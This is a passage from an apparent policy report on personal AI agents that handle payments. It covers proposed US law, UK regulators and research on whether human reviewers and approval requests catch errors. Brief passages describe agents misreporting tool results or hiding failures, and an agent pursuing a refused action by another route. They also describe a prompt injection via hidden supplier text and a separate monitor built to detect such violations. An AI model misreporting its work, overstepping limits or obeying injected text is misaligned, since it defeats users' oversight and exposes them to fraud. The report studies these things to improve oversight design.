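
Chase serves more than 87 million consumers, so it would probably pass the size threshold, while a local credit union would not. The draft counts personal finance services as online providers, but it is less clear whether the right to delegate covers payments. The clause granting that right lists online interactions, shopping decisions, content and account settings, but "financial accounts" appear only among the agent's duties. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office gives online banking as an example, which suggests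 that the omission was not deliberate.

The draft does not require a human to approve each action, but its duties make some requests for approval hard to do without. A prudent bookkeeper would phone Ruth before paying a $1,400 electricity bill with new bank details, so an agent that paid without asking would probably breach the duty of prudence. The FTC could also set terms for agents in particular settings, including how much authority a user may delegate, and could use that power to require approval for large payments. Neither terms of service nor user consent could waive the duties, so a provider could not avoid them with a clause like Wells Fargo's.

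The loyalty duty addresses conflicts of interest that a customer's approval cannot catch. Suppose one bank offers 4.2 percent, but the agent moves Ruth's spare $8,000 to a bank that offers 3.5 percent because that bank pays the agent provider a commission. Ruth loses $56 a year. Her approval screen would show the right amount going to an account in her own name, so she would have no reason to refuse. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief, notes that no current rule requires companies to disclose such conflicts and recommends a duty of loyalty for agents in consumer settings, particularly in finance. Warner's office would still allow commissions as long as the agent put the user's interests first.

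The draft is weaker on compensation. It has no clause that lets Ruth sue, and a provider is responsible for its agent's breaches only if they form a "pattern or practice". One wrong payment of $1,400 would probably not be enough. If the FTC sought a fine for a fault that affected 100,000 users, each user would count as a separate violation. The maximum civil penalty is over $50,000 per violation, so the theoretical total would exceed $5 billion. The draft would also set up a group of agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from agents' mistakes, but only harm to businesses and the government.

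Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that the conditions the Act needs exist yet. An agent can serve Ruth's interests only if it can tell what they are, and Ruth can hold it to its duties only if she can understand what it did. It is easy to record a simple preference like "don't touch the rent money," but harder to record how much risk she would accept for another $56.

### The UK regulators' position

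In the UK, a payment initiation service authorised by the FCA can already send a payment order from a customer's bank account with her consent. The bank can refuse it access only if it has objective evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent use. If a payment turns out to be unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first and recovers the money from the service if the service was at fault. EU law is much the same. An agent provider that got this kind of licence could therefore access Ruth's account without her password, and a regulator would supervise the provider directly.

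Meta has not taken that route yet. When it launched Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026, the agent could renew car insurance, chase refunds and shop, but could not see bank balances, according to Seers in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse*. Meta said it wanted to connect Muse to British banks after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needed.

The FCA, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Competition and Markets Authority and the communications regulator, Ofcom, coordinate their work on such products through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators want businesses to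 consider how consumers give an agent permission, how they know when it is acting, and who is responsible if it goes wrong.

The regulators then wrote to ministers on 16 November. According to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), they expect agent providers to meet the legal requirements before launch and to check later changes against them. The article adds that an update which reduces human oversight can change the legal position even if the product's purpose stays the same. For example, if Muse stopped asking before purchases under £50, Meta would have to check the rules again.

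On 24 November the FCA added the page *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) to its website. It warned technology companies that calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them from needing authorisation, as Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. The FCA also told regulated firms to prepare for customers who use agents. Firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and how the customer can get help. It asked them to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. British banks can therefore still refuse an unlicensed agent that logs in as Ruth, much as American banks do.

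The FCA expects firms to understand how much autonomy their own systems have and to control the risks "in real time and in stress situations", as Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* quotes it. A bank can do that for an agent it supplies or buys, but much less so for one that a customer brings.

*The Mills Review*, which the FCA commissioned on AI in retail finance, proposes a way to deal with this. Consumers could give an agent limited, revocable and verifiable authority, and the agent would have a verified identity separate from the customer's, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A bank could then see that Ruth's agent may pay up to £200 to known payees, and could refuse any other payment. But the UK has no legal definition of an agent's identity, and the review warns against rushing to write rules. The FCA plans to work with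 industry and AI companies on a framework that covers identity and delegated authority, according to Legal 500.

The other regulators negotiated with Meta directly. The Competition and Markets Authority got the company to change its consumer terms, and the Information Commissioner's Office agreed a voluntary arrangement to monitor Muse. Malcolm writes that the office will act against companies that rush to market without meaningful user controls.

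### Amazon and Perplexity

The same conflict has arisen over shopping accounts. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a user should have the same permissions as the user.

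In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a temporary order barring Perplexity from using Comet in password-protected Amazon accounts. The judge found it likely that Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold, and neither ruling decided the case. Amazon has since opposed other agents too. In September it blocked Muse from its marketplace, saying that the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, according to PYMNTS.

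The appeals court had already considered a similar question in 2016. Power Ventures had collected data from Facebook accounts with the users' permission, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that continuing broke the federal anti-hacking law, because the users' consent did not override Facebook's refusal. If courts apply that reasoning to agents, a bank that had told an agent provider in writing to stop could sue the provider even if Ruth had approved every payment.

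Target accepts purchases by agents but treats them as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). If Ruth's agent orders the wrong shoes there, she has to rely on the shop's returns policy. At Amazon she would have to place the order herself or use Amazon's own agent. Warner's draft would require Amazon to admit competing agents, but would let it turn away those that failed to register, repeatedly facilitated fraud or didn't meet reasonable security standards.

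## Do human reviewers catch errors?

The AI Act, Canada's rules for online advisers and Bank of America's policy on outgoing payments depend on human reviewers noticing when software proposes something wrong. Psychologists first tested whether reviewers do this in simulated flights, and economists have since tested it with real loans and investments.

Aoife, the officer who oversees the bank's credit scores, may not notice that a score is wrong. She may sense a problem but replace the score with a worse judgement. Or she may correct some scores but spoil so many others that the bank would have done better to rely on the software alone. Evidence that reviewers notice errors is therefore not enough to show that review is worthwhile.

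### Automation bias

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the irony is that the more a machine does, the more its operator's skills and awareness fade, so the operator is least ready to step in when it matters most.

Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 1999 that people working on flight tasks followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves. Participants also cross-checked less when the automation was present, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Researchers call this automation bias, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, which Ruth would make if she cancelled payment of a genuine electricity bill because her agent flagged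 it as fraud. Missing a problem that the software did not flag is an error of omission, such as approving the $1,400 invoice because the agent showed no warning beside it. Omissions are probably the bigger worry with payments, because an agent that had recognised the fraud would not have proposed the payment.

Expertise does not fully protect reviewers from an AI's errors. A 2020 study found that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because that figure is a share of errors, it doesn't show whether the AI made the clinicians more or less accurate overall.

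Some reviewers catch mistakes. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine mention child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. But in the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and repeated experience with it.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can provide it. He argued that these policies also do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors avoid blame for them. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. His review covers governments, not banks, and predates agents that act on accounts.

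### People and AI together

The largest body of evidence concerns how well people and AI perform together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. In one of the paper's examples, repeated in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 55 percent right, the AI got 73 percent, and people with the AI's help got 69 percent.

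When people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person usually lowered the score. Combining people with AI also lowered performance on decisions, which make up most of account oversight, and raised it on creating content. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

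Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since updated their earlier work to cover generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents find and read the studies, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. For example, if the better one averages 80 points with a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would average 76.5.

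The 2024 figure was a shortfall of 0.23. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the difference is not good evidence that reviewers are getting worse. Individual results also vary widely, and the researchers audited only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

A bank that already runs an agent needs to know whether adding a reviewer beats the agent alone, which is a slightly different question from the one these analyses answer. The bank also cares about what each mistake costs, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments, one of which is a $1,400 fraud. A reviewer catches such frauds half the time and wrongly holds 1 percent of the good payments, at a cost of $5 each in delay and phone calls. Adding the reviewer raises the average number of mistakes from one to about ten and a half, so accuracy falls. But it also cuts the expected loss from $1,400 to about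 $750, before the reviewer's wages.

The meta-analyses give strong reason to doubt that reviewers improve ordinary decisions. They provide much less evidence about rare and expensive errors, which are the main reason to have a human review payments.

### Loan officers and credit models

Lending offers better evidence, because repayments eventually show whose judgement was right. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) describes an experiment that randomly split 140,000 car loan applications between human underwriters and an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the algorithm did better on risky and complicated ones. This is a concern for the design of approval triggers, which usually send complicated cases to a person. However, the underwriters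 worked without the algorithm's advice, so the experiment did not test how well people oversee an algorithm.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested something closer to oversight with a company that supplies credit scores to 428 firms that sell to other businesses on credit. Half of the firms, chosen at random, got a slider to move the recommended credit line up or down, and the rest saw only the recommendation. The firms with the slider departed from the model more, and afterwards their customers paid more reliably and had better credit scores. The whole improvement came from private companies with no public accounts or social media presence. The extra discretion made no difference for other borrowers. Where several lenders competed for the same customer, it increased both credit risk and sales. One of the researchers sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

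A Chinese lender to small businesses provides the most detailed record of what reviewers add. It fully automated its lending in 2021 and brought people back in mid-2023. Its AI now recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 (*The Value of Man in AI + Man*, 2026).

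The average loan earned 13,153 yuan on the loan officers' terms, nearly 9 percent more than the estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's. But the officers did worse than the AI on about 43 percent of the loans, and their worst changes lost far more than their best ones gained. They also approved credit lines 27 percent larger than the AI recommended, so much of the gain came from lending more rather than catching mistakes. The estimate assumes that each borrower would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms.

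The conditions under which the officers worked mattered more than their average contribution, which was only 0.21 percentage points of the amount lent. The table shows the effects of those conditions on the same scale, converted from the standard deviations originally reported.

| Condition | Change in what the officer added |
|---|---|
| The officer used information from the interview, such as whether the family would help | Up 0.2 to 0.5 points |
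| The officer had a reason to be lenient or badly informed, such as a shared home town or a lag behind colleagues in approvals | Down 0.6 to 1.0 points |
| The officer was probably tired, or distrusted the model | Down 0.2 to 1.5 points |

Even the smallest of the harmful effects would cancel the average gain. The researchers inferred tiredness from busy hours and the days around national holidays, which is a rough measure. In July 2024 the company began judging officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, leniency did less damage, but tiredness and distrust did more.

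Incentives can also make reviewers less careful when no software is involved. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied a bank that experimented with paying officers by the volume of loans they made. The officers made 31 percent more loans, and the default rate rose by 24 percent. The approved loans looked no different on paper, but the officers had stopped acting on unfavourable things they learned about applicants. This supports the FSB's advice to reward reviewers for good decisions.

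Good overrides seem to be few and specific. Tian Lu, who ran a field experiment with loan evaluators, told Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that following the algorithm was sensible in most cases. Evaluators improved decisions when they overrode the model because they noticed that its stated reasons contradicted each other. These overrides led them to reject fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

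*Second Opinions*, a study of the American platform LendingClub, found that human reviewers could see risks the model missed. LendingClub randomly selected some borrowers for human review. The reviewers charged some borrowers more interest than others whose credit profiles looked identical, and these increases predicted defaults that the model had not.

The successful reviewers all had information, or a way of reading it, that the software lacked. Similarly, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient did. This is a reason for a household agent to put some questions to Ruth rather than to a bank employee. Only she knows that she already paid the $140 bill by phone, or that she lost her job in March. The employee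 would see much the same data as the software.

### Investors and their advisers

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested prior approval by a professional at one of Germany's largest savings banks. They trained a model to predict whether personal loans would default, and it was right 73 percent of the time. Then 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then again after seeing the model's risk rating. The bankers had the final say over the advice and earned money for being right.

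The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's in only 70 percent of cases, so they were not simply approving its output. They were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. That difference is small enough to be chance, and 27 bankers are too few to rule out a modest loss or gain in accuracy.

The bank's customers then received either the AI's advice or advice that bankers had produced with the AI. They followed the bankers' advice more, especially on riskier loans. A follow-up experiment suggested that they did so because they had more emotional trust in a person, not because they thought the advice was more accurate. This left customers better off because the advice was reasonably good, but the banker's name would presumably have led more customers to follow bad advice too.

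Clients can oversee their own robo-adviser at little cost. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) examines French employee savings plans in which a robot emails investors when their portfolio drifts too far from its target and lets them decide whether to act. Keeping that control cost investors about 0.025 percent a year compared with fully automatic rebalancing, or roughly €9 on the average plan of €34,811. Investors were less likely to follow the robot when markets fell in late 2018 and early 2020, which is when ignoring a long-term plan is most tempting. Brière works for the asset manager that supplied the data.

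Clients' results depend a lot on what happens if they do nothing. In a ten-week experiment in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026), British participants each managed £50 of experimental wealth. Some invested alone, some received a robot's advice, and others had a robot that carried out its own advice unless they overruled it. By the end, about 38 percent of those investing alone had moved everything into cash, compared with 25 percent of those who got advice and 0.4 percent of those whose robot acted by default. This last group was better off than the solo investors by the equivalent of almost £7.50. They also looked at their portfolios more often than the others.

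The robot's advice was optimal by design, so the experiment can't show how many people would have stopped a robot that was wrong. It measures what a household loses when it must approve good decisions one at a time.

### Reviewers and discrimination

Human reviewers may not correct a biased algorithm, though lawmakers often hope they will. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI designed to be either fair or biased. They followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not remove it, so some of the bias came from the professionals themselves. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account, concludes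 that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

A University of Washington experiment also found that people's hiring decisions mirrored AI bias. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Bias in their choices dropped by 13 percent when they first took a test meant to reveal unconscious associations.

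A reviewer is unlikely to notice discrimination in any case, because it rarely shows in a single file. If a lender approves 60 percent of men and 50 percent of equally qualified women, each refusal can look reasonable by itself. Someone has to count the decisions to see the disparity, which a compliance officer can do with a spreadsheet but Aoife cannot do from her queue of applications. Reviewing individual files can still help. *1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, reports that evaluators in a field experiment at an Asian microloan company made better decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations.

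### What improves review

Feedback on results has some of the best quantitative support, though the evidence is indirect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in one session and never learned whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included a condition with feedback. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between the human–AI combination and the better of the human or the AI alone.

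| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its advice | −0.31 | +0.30 |

The loss among studies with explanations but no feedback is the most certain of these figures. The gains with feedback could be due to chance, and no experiment deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. The pattern also fits poorly with the experiment in The Parliament Magazine, where people did not learn from experience. Still, reviewers who never hear how their decisions turned out have no obvious way to improve.

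Explanations alone have a mixed record. *Trusting the Tool* cites some research in which they increased over-reliance and some in which they reduced it because checking the AI's output was easier than doing the task. Ruth can easily check "this bill is ten times last month's." "This invoice appears consistent with your payment history" sounds just as helpful, but she would have to look up the history herself to check it. In the 2024 meta-analysis, confidence signals, such as a percentage beside each recommendation, did not explain which human-AI combinations succeeded.

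*Trusting the Tool* cites research that found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. The German bankers worked this way and kept their independence, but it did not make them more accurate. Independent judgment improves accuracy only if the reviewer has relevant knowledge.

Reviewers also miss more when errors are rare. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Wrong payments are rarer than that. Airports address this problem by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images of real bags. The planted payments that help a bank detect rubber-stamping could keep its reviewers alert in the same way. A reviewer who catches only half of all bad invoices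 has about one chance in a thousand of catching ten planted ones in a row. How much planted errors would help reviewers detect real payment fraud is unknown.

The better AI gets, the harder it is to keep reviewers attentive. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with better AI spent less effort and judged candidates less accurately than those with weaker AI.

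The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen with one button to pay and a five-step form to query the bill would likewise make reviewers less likely to question a wrong bill.

There is limited direct evidence for capping caseloads. The Chinese officers did worse at busy times, which suggests that overload does harm, but the researchers did not vary the workload themselves. Giving people and AI different parts of a task may help more than having both work on the same parts. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations that divided the work this way did better relative to the stronger of the two alone. For a suspicious invoice, the software could compare the bank details with earlier bills while Ruth says whether she was expecting it.

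### Agents that take many steps

Nearly all of this research gives the reviewer a single output to judge, such as a score or a recommendation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most studies use artificial checking tasks and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI systems in real settings.

Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that an agent is harder to check because it produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a person can read them. It may also misreport what a tool returned or hide a failure in its summary. Experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Their position paper doesn't measure how many errors developers miss by taking these shortcuts.

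Reviewers can miss errors made before the step they are asked to approve. Suppose the agent reads a fraudulent email saying that the electricity company has changed banks, and updates the saved bank details. A week later an invoice arrives, and the agent finds that it matches the saved details and asks Ruth to approve the payment. Her screen correctly shows that the payee matches her records. She could be as attentive as anyone in these studies and still approve, because the mistake happened a week earlier in a step that nobody showed her. She would have a real chance of catching the fraud if the agent asked her to approve the change to the saved details.

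Errors are harder to catch in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, about 18 percent of twenty-step tasks will contain at least one mistake, and a reviewer who sees only the last step has to infer what happened in the other nineteen. Many of those mistakes will be harmless, and a good agent will correct some of them itself.

The findings about private information should carry over well, since Ruth knows things about her own life that the agent can't work out by reasoning more. The findings about feedback carry over unevenly. Ruth learns within days if the agent overdraws her account, but she may never learn that it passed over a savings account with a better rate. If she doesn't, practice at approving transfers won't teach her to catch that error.

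## Do people check what they are asked to approve?

Ruth is neither trained nor paid to review approval requests. Payments are the best place to look for evidence of how well people like her check such requests, because the authentication rule has made Europeans approve many of their own payments for years.

### Frauds that the customer approved

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's joint *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* has the fullest figures. They run to the end of 2024, before agents could have made much difference. That year, customers used strong authentication for 77 percent of electronic credit transfers by value and 64 percent of card payments.

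The rule seems to work for card payments. Card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of authenticated ones within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and three times the rate when the merchant's bank was elsewhere. Banks choose which payments to exempt, so this is not a controlled test. But they mostly exempt the ones they think are safe, which should make the gap smaller.

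Credit transfers show the opposite pattern, with more fraud among authenticated transfers. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the kinds of payment involved. Banks tend to require authentication for large or risky transfers. Exempt transfers include those between a customer's own accounts and company payments over secure systems, which attract few fraudsters.

That explanation is probably right, but fraudsters have also changed their methods. Fraudulent credit transfers came to €2.5 billion in 2024, 24 percent more than the year before. Cases in which a fraudster had manipulated the customer into sending the money rose from 65 to 74 percent of the total, or from about €1.3 billion to over €1.8 billion. All other credit transfer fraud stayed at around €0.7 billion, so manipulation accounts for the whole increase. Customers bore about 85 percent of all credit transfer fraud losses, compared with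 38 percent for cards. Total fraudulent payments also rose in Ireland, by more than a quarter to €180 million in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).

These statistics count only successful frauds. The totals would be the same if ten people hung up on the fraudster for every one who paid, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of people fail to check. The statistics do show that compulsory approval often fails against a persuasive fraudster.

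People may also get little practice at spotting fraud. About one credit transfer in 50,000 is fraudulent, so someone who makes ten transfers a month would send a fraudulent one about every 400 years. Because approving without reading is almost always harmless, the habit is hard to break.

### What a fingerprint proves

Suppose Ruth approves the €1,400 invoice with her fingerprint. The bank now knows that she approved it and that nobody changed the amount or payee after she looked. It doesn't know why she agreed. She may believe she is paying the electricity company, or a caller claiming to be from her bank may be telling her which button to press. Payment Expert (2025) described such customers as people who "authenticate correctly and still send money to criminals".

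The EBA and ECB acknowledge that a customer can authenticate a payment without authorising it. The EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed to stop, but that manipulation will need new measures.

The payee-name check on euro transfers is very good at preventing genuine mistakes, according to The Paypers' *Staying ahead of modern payment fraud*, but it is less effective against fraud because scammers often use accounts whose names roughly match, or borrow somebody's legitimate account. AI also makes the scammer's story more convincing. The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report* describes criminals using it to pose as bank employees, police officers and company executives.

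An agent adds another way for a payment to go unchecked. Ruth may approve it with her fingerprint because she assumes the agent has already compared the invoice with her earlier bills, while the agent's maker assumed she would do that.

### Permission requests in coding tools

Most studies of approval requests are about programmers because they have used agents more heavily than most people. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, originally asked its user before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent by August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

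Most of the commands are harmless, so a 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test this, Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

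Anthropic also tried an automated check, in which a separate model looks at each action the agent proposes and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so adding human review after the check would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic sells the agent and gains when users interrupt it less. The testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so a programmer looking after her own company's database would probably read more carefully. In an earlier trial on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the automated check missed 17 percent. Some of those cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch some of them. Anthropic said the check was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

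The company has nevertheless made the check the default. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans no longer ask about each action unless the user has chosen otherwise. By then, according to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point turned the permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for typed system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In an earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions and gave it more autonomy as they gained experience.

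Some repeated approval reflects trust that the agent has earned, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that it may instead reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows the consequences. It analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and weak user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve everything, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge, such as a routine-looking command that ran a script whose contents the user could not see. Some reports had both problems.

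Approving payments differs from approving code in ways that mostly favour Ruth. A programmer may get hundreds of requests in a day, many of them hard to read, while Ruth's agent would ask her about a payee and an amount at most ten times a month. At that rate, she would take at least five months to answer 50 requests. The slow pace should protect her if attention wears down within a session, but not if it wears down with every request she ever answers, and Anthropic's test can't show which is the case.

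Payments are harder for Ruth to check in one respect, because a fraudster deliberately makes his invoice look normal. The command in Anthropic's test looked dangerous, and 86 percent of the testers still approved it.

### Small purchases on an ordinary day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the evidence closest to Ruth's situation. The study tested 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, 11 that the person's instructions required and seven that went beyond them.

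One group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions. For another group, a model let some actions through and asked people about the rest. The last group set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The table shows how often people approved an action they hadn't requested when the agent asked.

| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Software decided when to ask | Own rules decided when to ask |
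|---|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Selection may explain part of the difference, because people saw no requests for actions they had set to "never". But it explains little of the spending results, because 31 of the 35 people in the group chose "ask" for money. Even if the other four would have refused the insurance, 54 percent of the group would have approved it.

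Asking less often did not make people more careful either. The software cut requests from 18 to 10, and seven of those were for things the person had never asked for. People still approved almost half of them. The group that saw every request spent about eight seconds on each.

The groups were small, the money was imaginary, and Yan added late recruits only to the group that set rules. The unrequested purchase was also not a fraud, and some people may have wanted the insurance. Those who approved it at the agent's suggestion might also have bought it on an airline's checkout page.

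British surveys suggest that people want to be asked before AI acts for them. Lewis Silkin cites a report by the UK's digital regulators in which 66 percent of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11 percent trusted it to place an order. In another survey, 60 percent said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. People who responded to the regulators said it was essential to have approval before an action, confirmation before a purchase, spending limits and clear "off" switches.

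Judging by their rules, Yan's participants wanted much the same, but they often approved the requests they received. They also reported feeling highly in control, whichever design they used. The surveys are good evidence that customers will demand approval requests, but not that they will use them well. The 11 percent figure may not last if shoppers, like programmers, delegate more as they gain experience.

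### Requests that people read

Changing what a request shows seems to help more than changing how often it appears. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers recruited through social media 12 agent requests each, six of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but text hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but the problem lies in an earlier step.

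| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

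Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence in a sentence, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. The summary saved about five seconds compared with the log. It did not help people catch violations that depended on several earlier steps, and they approved 7 of 30 of these with either design. Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than Ruth does, yet they still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best design.

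A good request for the €1,400 payment would put last month's €140 beside it, state that the bank details are new and let Ruth open the earlier invoice. At 33 seconds each, ten such requests a month would take her less than six minutes. A programmer who received 100 a day would spend 55 minutes on them, so a design that is impractical for coding could work for household bills.

The agent should not write the summary that the person reads, since a fraudster may already have deceived it. Hossain and colleagues built a separate monitor that records what the agent did and ignores what the agent reports. It detected 89 percent of 120 violations. When the monitor could also block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43 to 5 percent. But any violation the monitor misses will not appear in the summary.

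People also seem to pay more attention to plans than to single steps. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. They probably reject most of those plans because they want something done differently, not because they have spotted a danger, but they must at least be reading them. Ruth's agent could send her a plan on the 28th of each month that lists each payment due the next month beside the last payment to the same payee. An extra zero would stand out. An unexpected invoice on the 5th would still need its own request.

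A refusal also has to stop the agent from pursuing the same result another way. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on by another route, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. If Ruth refuses the €1,400 payment, the agent should treat the whole invoice as refused, including any instalments, until she says otherwise.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at carefully chosen points to make people stop and think. For payments, the obvious friction is a delay, but there seem to be no published measurements of how many scams a delay of a few hours prevents. Instant transfers, which arrive within seconds, provide some indirect evidence. In the EU countries with complete data, the number of instant transfers roughly doubled over three years, while the number of fraudulent ones rose by 175 percent.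 But the value of the fraud grew more slowly than the value of the payments. Fraud recalls, in which a bank tries to get the money back, are ten times as common for instant payments as for standard transfers, according to The Paypers. Speed is only part of the reason, since households make most instant payments and companies make many of the slower ones.

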